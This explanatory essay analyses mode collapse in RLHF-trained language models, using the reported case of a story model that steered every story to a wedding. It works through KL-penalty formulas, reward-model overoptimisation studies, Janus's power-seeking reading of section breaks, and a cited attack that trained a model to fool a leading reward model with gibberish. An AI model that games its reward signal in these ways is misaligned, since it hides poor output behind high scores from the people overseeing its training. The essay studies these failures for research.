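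Which topic scores highest may then depend on the base model from which the scorer was built. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same base model ranked words more alike, even after allowing for their performance on a standard benchmark. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares a Llama model with Gemma models of three sizes, using scores derived from the models' own word probabilities. In each comparison, "Freedom" was at the Llama end of the scale and "Love" at the Gemma end. The 2019 reward model also began as a copy of the language model, which the team had trained on novels. If the wedding model's scorer started the same way, its high scores for weddings could come as much from fiction as from any labeller's judgements.

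Measurements on current models make a large topic effect plausible, but it is still a guess that weddings had the largest one. OpenAI released its 2019 code and some of the human labels, so a researcher could train a similar scorer and use it to score the same openings continued with a wedding, a birth, a reunion and a rescue, each written well and badly. No published test of this kind is known.

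### Can every story reach a wedding?

Fiction can easily turn to weddings, because almost any character can marry, receive an invitation or remember a sister's wedding. A few paragraphs are then enough to involve the other characters.

But training can only reinforce what the policy writes. Suppose the reference model moves the story from the police counter to a wedding once in ten million continuations. A run of two million continuations, the number used in 2019, would probably never produce that move, even if every one of them continued Pearl's story. The 2019 set-up made detours harder still, because its continuations were short and any that lacked a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 received a fixed score of −1, whatever the topic.

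The policy can first be rewarded for weddings in love stories, where the reference model already writes them fairly often. Training on one prompt also changes what the policy writes for others, so this reward may make weddings slightly more likely in crime stories too. Eventually a crime story includes a wedding and scores well, which makes weddings in crime stories more likely still. If so, a topic that the policy almost never wrote about for a given prompt at the start of training could later appear often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

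The section break that Janus reported is another route to a wedding. A model that can end any story and start a new one can get there from anywhere, if it has enough room and the gain in score outweighs the KL penalty.

The only evidence on this point is the recollection that the staff's fiction prompts all led to weddings. If accurate, it supports the premise for stories, but nobody measured how often the reference model wrote about weddings or when weddings began to appear more often during training.

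## How hard the reward is optimised

When a model is trained with a scorer that favours weddings and a KL penalty of weight β, a short formula gives the policy that training approaches. The formula shows that a modest reduction in β can take the model from writing an occasional wedding to writing one in nearly every story.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let x be the opening of a story and y a possible continuation. The reference model gives y the probability ρ(y|x), the policy gives it π(y|x), and the scorer gives it the reward r(x,y). For each opening, training tries to maximise

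Σ π(y|x) · r(x,y) − β · Σ π(y|x) · ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where both sums run over all possible continuations. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, and β is the number of points of reward that the policy loses for each nat of divergence. The best possible policy is

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

exp(r/β) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power r/β. Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all continuations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since Z(x) is the same for every continuation of an opening, researchers often leave it out and write π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

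The proof starts by rearranging the formula to give r = β ln(π*/ρ) + β ln Z. With this substituted for r, training maximises β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence. The reference model is the prior belief about what a text looks like, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the best policy is the updated belief. Without a penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring text or texts. They argue that the penalty lets a model keep its fluency and variety because the best policy still depends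 on the prior. But when β is small, even small differences in reward become strong evidence that can outweigh the prior.

In practice, training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward for a small model by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, the policies still fell well short of this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of a training run than to where it stops.

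### A wedding at three values of β

Suppose the reference model turns 0.1% of its stories into weddings, and a wedding scores 4 points more than anything else. These numbers are invented, since nobody outside OpenAI knows the real ones. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the weight of weddings by exp(4), or about 55, which raises it from 0.001 to 0.055. Everything else keeps its weight of 0.999. Weddings then make up 0.055 / (0.055 + 0.999), or 5.2%, of the stories.

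| β | Factor for weddings, exp(4/β) | Share of weddings | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 2,981 | 74.9% | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 8.9 million | 99.99% | 6.9 |

Halving β squares the factor, so the share of stories about weddings rises abruptly. A developer who tried β = 1 would see a wedding in one story out of twenty and might not be concerned. At β = 0.5, three stories out of four would be about weddings.

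Half the stories contain a wedding when the reward advantage divided by β equals the logarithm of the odds against a wedding in the reference model. In this example, that happens at β = 0.58. For a love story in which the reference model writes a wedding 1% of the time, it happens at β = 0.87. For a crime story in which the chance is one in a million, β has to fall to 0.29. As the penalty weakens, weddings therefore become common first in the stories where they were already most likely, and last in those where they were least likely. Janus had speculated that separate attractors merge into one as training goes on. The formula gives a similar result without further assumptions, though no one has observed this in a real model.

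The formula may also explain why the wedding stories read well. If all wedding stories get the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between the probabilities of a sensible story and a clumsy one stays the same as in the reference model. The policy would then write about weddings more often, but in the same way as the reference model.

### What fits within 10 nats

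The researchers adjusted β during the 2019 sentiment runs because runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences. They lowered β when the divergence was below the 10-nat target and raised it when the divergence was above, by at most 2% at a time. The policy could therefore diverge by about 10 nats, and training favoured whichever changes raised the score most.

Among policies that always write about weddings, the one that diverges least from the reference model keeps the relative probabilities of that model's wedding stories and drops everything else. Each remaining story becomes 1,000 times more likely, so the divergence is ln(1000) = 6.9 nats. This is below the budget of 10 nats, so the budget does not necessarily prevent complete over-focus. A policy could stay within it while writing only about one topic, provided the reference model reaches that topic more than once in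 about 22,000 continuations.

Whether the policy would use its budget this way depends on what else the same nats could achieve. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their learned reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's text. Suppose that the scores within each topic follow a bell curve with that spread. Raising the average of such a curve by s points takes s²/2 nats, so 10 nats could raise the average score of stories on the original topic by about 4.5 points. If the policy uses 6.9 nats to switch to weddings, the other 3.1 can still raise the average by 2.5 points. Switching therefore gives a higher reward if weddings start with an advantage of more than 2 points. With a budget of 20 nats, an advantage of 1.2 points is enough. A larger budget thus allows a smaller bias in the scorer to change the topic, which may explain how a "weak predictor" that moderately favoured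 weddings could have led the policy to write about nothing else.

The 10-nat target was also an average over openings. If weddings have a probability of 1% after half the openings and one in a million after the rest, writing about them every time requires 4.6 nats in the first group and 13.8 in the second, an average of 9.2.

In the published runs, however, the model had only 24 tokens to move a story from a police counter to a wedding party. If the reference model does this in one continuation in ten million, doing it every time requires a KL divergence of 16.1 nats from that model. If one continuation in twenty already contains a smile, putting one in all of them requires only 3 nats, which fits the smiling constables in the published samples. In a story of several hundred tokens, the reference model has many more chances to reach a wedding, so always including one requires less divergence.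 A limit on divergence that kept the 2019 model on its subject might not have done so for a model that wrote longer stories.

### Training with no penalty at all

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on the automatic sentiment score without a KL penalty. It wrote nearly the same gibberish whatever the opening, with an average score of about +8.0. They then tried an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable text, with a target of 30 nats of entropy per continuation. The score again reached about +8.0, and the text now varied, with different adverbs and sometimes the name Liam or Chloe. But it was still gibberish, and all six printed samples contain "Love this ride".

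The reason is easy to see if one splits the KL divergence into two parts:

KL(π, ρ) = −(entropy of π) − (average of ln ρ(y|x) over the policy's text).

The KL penalty has two parts. The first acts as an entropy bonus, which favours unpredictable text of any kind. The second discourages text to which the reference model assigns low probability. With only the entropy bonus, a random adverb scores as well as a sensible one. The team relied on the KL penalty to encourage "coherence and topicality", which disappeared without it.

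Training on a sentiment score can thus end in relevant cheerful text, in fluent text about a favourite topic, or in gibberish. According to the formula, these outcomes appear in that order as β falls. Suppose the invented example also includes a nonsense string that scores 6 points more than a wedding. If the reference model gives each of its 24 tokens a chance of about one in 4,000, the string has a probability of roughly e⁻²⁰⁰. Above β = 0.58, most stories stay on their subject. Weddings dominate between 0.58 and about 0.03, and the nonsense dominates below that. The range for fluent over-focus is wide because weddings, though rare in ordinary fiction, are far more probable than a string of random words.

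Even a top-ranked reward model can give gibberish high scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked the model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. They trained a language model on the reward model's scores, without a KL penalty, but replaced each token it wrote with another according to a fixed scheme before scoring, so that the scorer received nonsense. In the more successful version of the attack, the nonsense scored an average of +43.78, compared with +17.48 for answers from GPT-5, and all 800 samples beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.42, which suggests that the scorer rejects most nonsense and that training found exceptions. Although the scorer would reward these strings, a policy in normal use is unlikely to start producing them because the reference model gives them a low probability.

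### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic study of how far developers can push a reward before the text gets worse. Human judgments were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices in 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained policies on the proxies and used the gold model to check the results.

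The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the penalty.) The a term gives the initial gain, and b determines how soon the proxy's errors catch up with it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln d = a/b − 1. The score is back to its starting value when d is e times as large, or when the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. If the best policy is at 10 nats, then by this curve a policy at 74 nats is no better than one with no reward training at all. Larger proxies and more data led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly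 better than chance. Using a larger policy did not noticeably change the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

The same curve appeared in methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that this curve fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

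When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, they found that the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence. The experiment is better evidence than a general statement in a textbook, although Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings.

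These curves provide limited evidence about over-focus. The gold model, like the proxy, scores each answer separately, so its score doesn't measure variety across answers. A policy that wrote about a wedding for every prompt could keep a good gold score if the gold model also scored weddings highly. A falling gold score doesn't identify over-focus either, since longer answers or invented facts could also cause it.

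The divergence also doesn't measure how much a reader would notice. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Their other method, best-of-n sampling, involves no training on the reward. It draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1,000, the divergence is about 5.9 nats. If one continuation in a thousand is a wedding and weddings always score best, about 63% of the stories that reach the reader would be about weddings, because that is how often a batch of 1,000 contains at least one.

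### When a few texts have enormous scores

The examples so far have used moderate scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked what happens if the scorer occasionally makes an enormous mistake. They wrote the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of the text and X is the scorer's error. What happens depends on the tail of the distribution of X, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. A bell curve has a light tail.

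When the reward has a heavy tail, a policy can earn a very high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. Suppose that texts scoring above t have a probability of 1/t³ in the reference model, and that the policy writes such a text with probability 10/t. At t = 1,000, the policy does this once in a hundred texts, which adds about 10 points to the average reward and produces a divergence of roughly 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it does this once in 100,000 texts for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all the text is then ordinary, so its true value hardly changes even though the proxy reward rises a lot. No positive β prevents this, because the divergence can be made as small as necessary.

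Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors have light tails and are independent of true value, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that true value has no upper bound and its own tail is light. But independence is a strong condition, and a scorer that overrates weddings violates it if wedding stories differ in quality from others. The paper gives an example in which the errors average zero at every level of true value but are large only for middling texts. Selecting for extreme proxy scores then favours middling texts whose errors happen to inflate their scores, and the average true value returns to its starting level.

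To see which case applies in practice, the team examined two open reward models with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, and one was ambiguous. The team also searched for token sequences with exceptional scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would require over 13 nats and add less than 0.03 points to the average reward. This is some evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the later attack by Zhang and colleagues found far higher scores on a newer model. High scores for gibberish do not by themselves make a tail heavy, since the gibberish may be so improbable that the policy would need too many nats to use it.

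Heavy tails are a poor explanation for the wedding parties. They would make a policy write an occasional extreme text among normal stories, whereas OpenAI's model reportedly arrived at a wedding every time. The invented example produced the same result with a fixed advantage of 4 points and no heavy tail. The paper's discussion of fixed KL targets, like the one from 2019, is more relevant to OpenAI's model. Kwa and colleagues think a policy under such a limit would likely end up with almost no gain in true value, because when the reward from exploiting the scorer is already large, giving up some quality frees more of the KL budget than exploiting the scorer less often would. They support this with a toy model but do not prove it. In a story, the quality given up could be its connection to the opening.

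### What the penalty leaves uncharged

KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured, and the usual penalty uses a direction that allows narrowing. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that this direction penalises a policy for writing things that are unlikely under the reference model, but not for dropping things that the reference model would have written. A policy can therefore narrow to a few of the reference model's usual outputs and incur only a small penalty. In the wedding example, the divergence levels off at 6.9 nats. It is still 6.9 nats at β = 0.1, where all other topics have a combined probability of about 4 in 10¹⁵. Measured in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, the divergence would be about 33 nats and would continue to rise as the other topics became rarer.

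Reversing the penalty might therefore seem to be the remedy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that it is not a complete one. The paper deals with models that learn to solve problems by different strategies, but the argument applies equally to topics. If the best strategy leads every other by at least Δ points, a reversed penalty leaves the others with a combined share of at most β/Δ times their original share. For the wedding example, this works out as follows:

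| β | Weddings under the usual penalty | Weddings under the reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 75.0% |
| 0.5 | 74.9% | 87.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 93.8% |

At β = 1, the reversed penalty gives weddings a much larger share than the usual penalty does. It preserves other topics better only when β is small, because their share then falls in proportion to β rather than exponentially. At β = 0.25, about one story in sixteen would still be about something other than weddings, compared with one in 8,900 under the usual penalty.

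*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which studies models that score reasoning steps, proves that under the usual penalty the best policy gives every possible action a probability above zero if the reference model did. This follows directly from the formula, since exp(r/β) is never zero. The paper claims that the penalty therefore prevents mode collapse, but a model that writes about weddings in 8,899 out of 8,900 stories can meet the same condition, and a reader would still call that a collapse.

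*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to narrow to maximising average reward. The KL term only counteracts this pressure, so developers have to tune it. The paper proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the probability that the policy already gives it. Under that rule, writing about a wedding would earn less reward as weddings became more common in the model's output. An ordinary sentiment score does not adjust for how common an outcome is.

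A policy may also be unable to represent the ideal mixture that the formula describes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this using very small models that choose each token based only on the previous one, with a reward of 1 for valid text and 0 for invalid text. In runs from eight random base models, the share of valid output rose towards 100% while entropy fell towards zero. Other models of the same simple type came much closer to the intended distribution, so training had missed better mixtures that such models could represent. It is unclear how much of this carries over to large language models, which can represent far more complicated mixtures.

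A stronger penalty can preserve variety, but how much it harms performance differs greatly between tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small language model with six values of β, the penalty's strength, between 0.001 and 0.3. On a task called PantryPlan, the highest value kept the diversity score at 0.931, close to the untrained model's 0.91, and the model solved 82.5% of problems in at least one of eight attempts. Another method, which rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training, reached 0.557 and 79.7%. On a mathematical task called MathIR, the same penalty left a diversity score of only 0.099 and reduced the share of problems solved to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for the rehearsal method. Staying close to the reference model apparently helped on PantryPlan but hindered learning on MathIR. If training starts from a model that already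 writes good fiction, a strong penalty may do little harm, but none of these experiments tested stories.

### Two readings of the section break

Janus read the wedding model's section break as possible power-seeking, in the technical sense of moving to a position from which more outcomes are within reach. The earlier text no longer constrains what comes after a section break, so the break gives the model more options. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus predicted that the model would use section breaks more often when the opening offered no short and plausible route to a wedding, that it would use them more often after further optimisation, and that other overoptimised RLHF models would behave in similar ways.

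A simpler reading needs only the formula. For two continuations of the same opening, Z(x) cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities becomes

π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) = (ρ(y₁|x) / ρ(y₂|x)) · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

Let y₁ be a section break followed by a wedding, and y₂ a smooth transition to a wedding. If both get the same reward, the exponential is 1. If the reference model is then ten times more likely to produce the break, so is the best policy, whatever the value of β. Section breaks are common in novels, so a model of fiction could easily give one a higher probability than a police officer suddenly inviting three strangers to a wedding.

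This reading accounts for the first prediction. In a love story, a smooth transition to a wedding is likely from the start, so the break has no advantage. When the opening is far from any wedding, smooth transitions become so improbable that the break may be easier.

The second prediction also follows. Suppose the reference model reaches a wedding through a break once in a million continuations and through a smooth transition once in ten million, and that a wedding scores 4 points more than anything else. The policy then uses the break in 0.3% of stories at β = 0.5, 82% at β = 0.25 and 91% at β = 0.2. Breaks become far more frequent with stronger optimisation, but the ratio between the two routes remains ten to one. If the break also leads to a slightly happier text, perhaps because the new story does not have to explain what became of the gang, the ratio will rise too as β falls. The third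 prediction follows if there is another favourite topic that is easier to reach in a new story.

The readings overlap more than they seem to. In the best policy, the probability of the next token is its probability in the reference model multiplied by an average of exp(r/β) over everything that might follow. A section break gains probability because many high-scoring stories can follow it. The formula therefore raises the probability of tokens that leave options open, but only because of the scores those options lead to. The stronger claim would be that training gave the model a general tendency to keep its options open, even where this does not raise the score.

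An opening already set at a wedding party would distinguish the formula's prediction from that of a general tendency to increase options. The story can continue at the wedding, whereas a section break risks starting a new story about a lower-scoring subject. If only one new story in a hundred is about a wedding, then under the formula a strongly optimised policy produces breaks about a hundred times less often than the reference model. A general tendency to increase options would make breaks more common, because a break still frees the model from its earlier text.

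A second check would use the original openings. Researchers could measure how often the reference model takes each route, score the results and calculate how often the policy should use a section break at the run's β. More breaks than that would need another explanation, but researchers would have to continue the run for longer to rule out unfinished training as the cause. Neither test is possible on the original case without the wedding model or its samples. The simpler reading is preferable for now, since the one reported section break is what we would expect if it were correct.

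## Whether an accurate reward would narrow the output too

Korbak and colleagues, who interpret the KL penalty as Bayesian updating, argue that training for reward alone narrows what a model writes even if the reward is exactly right. In their view, a better scorer would not be enough to prevent this narrowing, even if a poor scorer and a weak penalty together produced the wedding parties.

### The argument for collapse

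Their argument has three premises:

1. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so as to raise the average reward of the texts it writes.
2. An average cannot exceed the highest value in it, so no policy can beat one that always writes the highest-scoring text.
3. If a single text has the highest score, giving any probability to another text lowers the average.

A policy trained to the end without a penalty therefore writes only one text. Suppose a fair judge gives one wedding toast 10 points and another 9.9. A policy that alternates between them averages 9.95, while one that always writes the first averages 10. Training therefore eliminates the second toast, even though the reward scores both accurately.

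Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from reward misspecification, where the reward doesn't match what people want, and from poor exploration, where training misses some good texts. Even if training sampled every possible text equally often and the reward matched human preferences perfectly, the best policy would still be the collapsed one. They cite losses of fluency and variety in models trained for reward on translation, summarisation, story generation and other tasks. These losses show that narrowing happens in practice, but they are weak evidence that an accurate reward causes it, because the rewards in those experiments were presumably imperfect.

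For simplicity, the argument leaves out the prompt and treats a model as one distribution over whole texts. For a model that answers many prompts, the same reasoning applies to each prompt separately and gives one text per prompt, and these texts may have nothing in common.

### Ties between equally good texts

The third premise may be false for creative writing, where many toasts could be equally good. Korbak and colleagues accept that if several texts share the top score, the best policy writes only those texts. The average reward is the same however the policy divides its probability among them, so the objective allows varied output but doesn't reward it more than repeating one of those texts.

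An experiment by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2021) suggests that letting many texts tie for the highest reward does little to preserve variety. They gave a language model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text, so a second mention added nothing. The model still lost most of its variety and mentioned Paris as often as possible. Repetition may have helped during training, because a model that picks its words partly at random is less likely to miss the word altogether if it has many chances to produce it.

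*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gives a more general explanation. The proof treats training as a choice among fixed outcomes. Let pᵢ be the current probability of outcome i, and let aᵢ be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. If the policy has one adjustable number for each outcome and follows the slope of the average reward, then

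rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Training multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability, because the policy learns only from the outputs it samples. Suppose two good toasts each earn 1 point and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, while a bad toast earns nothing and has a probability of 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both good toasts have an advantage of 0.2. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. The more common toast's lead grows although both earn the same reward, and it grows faster as it widens.

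The paper concludes that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal, but the equation does not quite support this. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and nothing changes. In the example with the bad toast, the average reward approaches 1 as that toast disappears, so the updates that separate the other two shrink. In the idealised equation the leading toast still takes over eventually, but a real training run may stop long before that. The equation also leaves out the effect of a KL penalty. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also attributes collapse to the update rule, and proposes one that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

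*Expected Return* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the multiplier. If no reward is negative, the policy can then settle where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. With weddings at 8 points, friendly constables at 5 and no other outcomes, 62% of stories would be about weddings. This split depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 100 points to both scores makes no difference to ordinary training, but here it would reduce the share of weddings to 51%. A log-odds score can be negative, so it would first have to be shifted, and the size of the shift would affect the mixture.

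In practice, the method estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears in a group of samples. One experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Ordinary training found both early on but ended up at the first destination almost every time, despite a bonus for entropy. With the adjusted reward, the policy continued to visit both. The team also trained language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems that each have several valid solutions, and measured the share of those solutions that the models found:

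| Task | Ordinary training | Inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring causes | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding logical rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

Both methods included a KL penalty, so the penalty alone did not preserve the variety. But the results depended on the settings. The 43.9% on the first task came from groups of 16 samples, and groups of four gave only 17.6%. The method also does not work directly with algorithms that learn from a separate estimate of future reward, such as PPO with a learned critic, which is common in RLHF.

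For stories, someone would also have to decide which texts count as the same outcome. If every differently worded wedding story counted as a new outcome, each would look rare and the adjustment would not limit weddings.

### What the KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, the best policy no longer gives all its probability to one text, so Korbak and colleagues regard the penalty as the solution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best policy can still be extremely narrow at commonly used values of β. If two texts are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 points higher, then at β = 0.001 the policy writes it about 10⁴³ times as often. That small difference in reward may be accurate, but a reader would never see the lower-scoring text.

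When two texts have the same reward, the penalised optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In the grid experiment, if all paths started out equally likely, the ratio between the destinations would stay at five to one. The penalty therefore preserves existing variety among equally good texts, but does not make a rare text as likely as a common one. That happens only if the rare text has a higher reward and β is small enough. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the rarer text's reward is 0.25 points higher and its log probability under the reference model is 1.9 lower, so it becomes the more likely of the two once β falls below about 0.13.

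The title of their paper overstates the result, since they also show that several good outputs remain likely at some values of β. They attribute narrowing to weak penalties and to reference models that already favour one good answer. Trained models also may not reach the optimum, and Conjecture found no consistent narrowing in a small test of an RLHF model.

### When one answer is best

Christiano argued that such narrowing is not always a fault. Discussing the argument by Korbak and colleagues, he wrote that a model should often converge to zero entropy, because the best action is not random. He later made a similar point about text-davinci-002. If a user asks whether something is true and the model assigns that a probability of 80%, the intended behaviour is to answer "Probably" every time. A model that sampled from its beliefs would say "Yes" to about four users in five and "No" to the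 rest.

He seems clearly right about questions of this kind, and Korbak and colleagues partly agree, accepting that there is a case for caring only about the single best translation or summary. But they also give reasons to preserve the distribution. It shows how uncertain the model is, and the single most likely output is often poor, so methods that use the whole distribution can find a better one.

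Where people do want variety, Christiano would include it in the reward. If someone asks for ten story ideas, the tenth is worth less the more it resembles the first nine, and a reward that reflected this would discourage repetition. He saw keeping the output close to the original model's text, as the KL penalty does, as a stopgap. He thought the penalty was useful mainly because it kept the model exploring and stopped it from changing faster than the reward model could keep up.

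But Christiano conceded that the usual RLHF reward cannot express this preference, because it depends on only one prompt and one completion, while people's preferences also depend on what else the model writes. He was replying to a comment about asking a model for a random number from 0 to 100, where no number is a worse answer than another but the model should not give everyone the same one. He thought that training would still reach a reasonable mixture in the limit, but that it might need orders of magnitude more labels.

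A reward can score every text accurately and still omit something the designers care about. Suppose a speechwriting model gives every bride's father the same excellent toast. Korbak and colleagues would call the training objective flawed, and Christiano would call the reward incomplete. Both descriptions fit, and scoring individual toasts more carefully would not solve the problem.

### Raters who disagree

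An accurate reward is also harder to define when people want different things. Suppose 75% of people prefer one answer and 25% prefer another. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly scores the majority's answer ln 3, or about 1.1 points, higher. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the best policy produces the majority's answer 75% of the time at β = 1, 90% at β = 0.5 and 99.6% at β = 0.2. The policy therefore matches the split in preferences only at β = 1, even though the reward represents it exactly.

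Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied how training on divided preferences changes a model's default answers. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible. Each question offered two reasonable actions that express opposite cultural values. For each of six pairs of values, they simulated populations that agreed unanimously, split 75/25 or split 55/45. Each training question received only one vote. In a 75/25 population, the vote went to the majority's side on a random three quarters of the questions and to the other side on the rest.

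They fitted reward models to these votes and used them to train Llama-3.1, a model from Meta. They then asked new questions without saying which values to apply, and counted how often the model considered the majority's answer more likely:

| Population | New questions on which the reward model favoured the majority's side | Trained model, β = 0.2 | Trained model, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 96–100% | 52% | 92% |
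| 75/25 | 90–100% | 58% | 93% |
| 55/45 | 46–85% | 47% | 70% |

(The paper defines β the other way round, so that a larger value means a weaker penalty. The table uses the penalty's weight, and the ranges cover the twelve reward models for each kind of population.)

At the weakest penalty, dissenting votes on a quarter of the training questions made almost no difference, because the reward models had turned a preference that held on the other three quarters into one that held on nearly all new questions. For the 55/45 populations, the typical gap between the two answers' scores was at most 0.01 points. But at β = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so which answer scores higher matters more than the size of the gap. On average, these reward models favoured the majority's side on about 68% of the training questions, close to the trained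 model's 70%.

The study has some weaknesses. Each configuration had only one training run, and the trained models often put less than 40% of their next-token probability on the two answer letters that the researchers compared. But free-text answers moved in the same direction. On a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is fully on the trained side, free-text answers after training on unanimous votes averaged 4.42 at the strongest penalty and 6.16 at the weakest.

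Narrowing affected instructed answers as well as default ones. In a separate experiment, Dierking and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 directly on one side's answers, without a reward. The share of new questions on which it could take either side when instructed fell from 88% to 0.9%. The share rose to 95% after they trained it to recognise which answer matched which value, but the model still chose the originally trained side by default on 90% of questions.

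### Raters who prefer the typical

Even raters who agree may share a bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar and predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · ln ρ(y|x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The reference model's probability ρ(y|x) measures how typical the answer is. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models measured typicality.

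With this reward, the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to

ρ(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The power γ is greater than 1, so it increases the ratios between the reference model's probabilities, much as a lower temperature does. Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the reference model produces one three times as often as the other. With the penalty alone, the ratio would stay at 3 to 1. Typicality bias raises it to 9 to 1 if α equals β, and to 243 to 1 if α is four times β.

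*Verbalized Sampling* concludes that even a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation could lead to mode collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) agrees and adds that collecting more preference data would not remove the effect. A reward model that reproduces the raters' bias predicts their ratings accurately but does not accurately measure usefulness. Korbak and colleagues make a different claim, because their argument for collapse does not depend on such bias.

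The estimate of α is also hard to interpret. Two equally correct answers can differ in quality, and a predictable answer may be easier to follow, so α may partly measure real quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Their estimate of 0.57 therefore cannot go directly into γ.

As a remedy, the paper proposes asking a model for several answers with their probabilities. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once worked about as well. With either prompt, the trained models could still produce answers they seldom gave when asked for a single answer.

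### One topic per prompt or one topic for all

An accurate reward can therefore narrow the answers to a single prompt, at least when the penalty is weak and one answer is slightly better than the rest. For every story to be about a wedding, the reward must also give too little weight to the prompt. In the earlier breakdown of the score, b is a story's value regardless of the opening, and c is how well it suits the opening. A wedding's advantage in b must exceed its disadvantage in c for every opening.

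If c outweighs b, the model might write the same police story every time, but the prompt would still determine the topic. The Reddit summaries that Kirk and colleagues studied fit this pattern, since they lost variety mainly among outputs for the same prompt.

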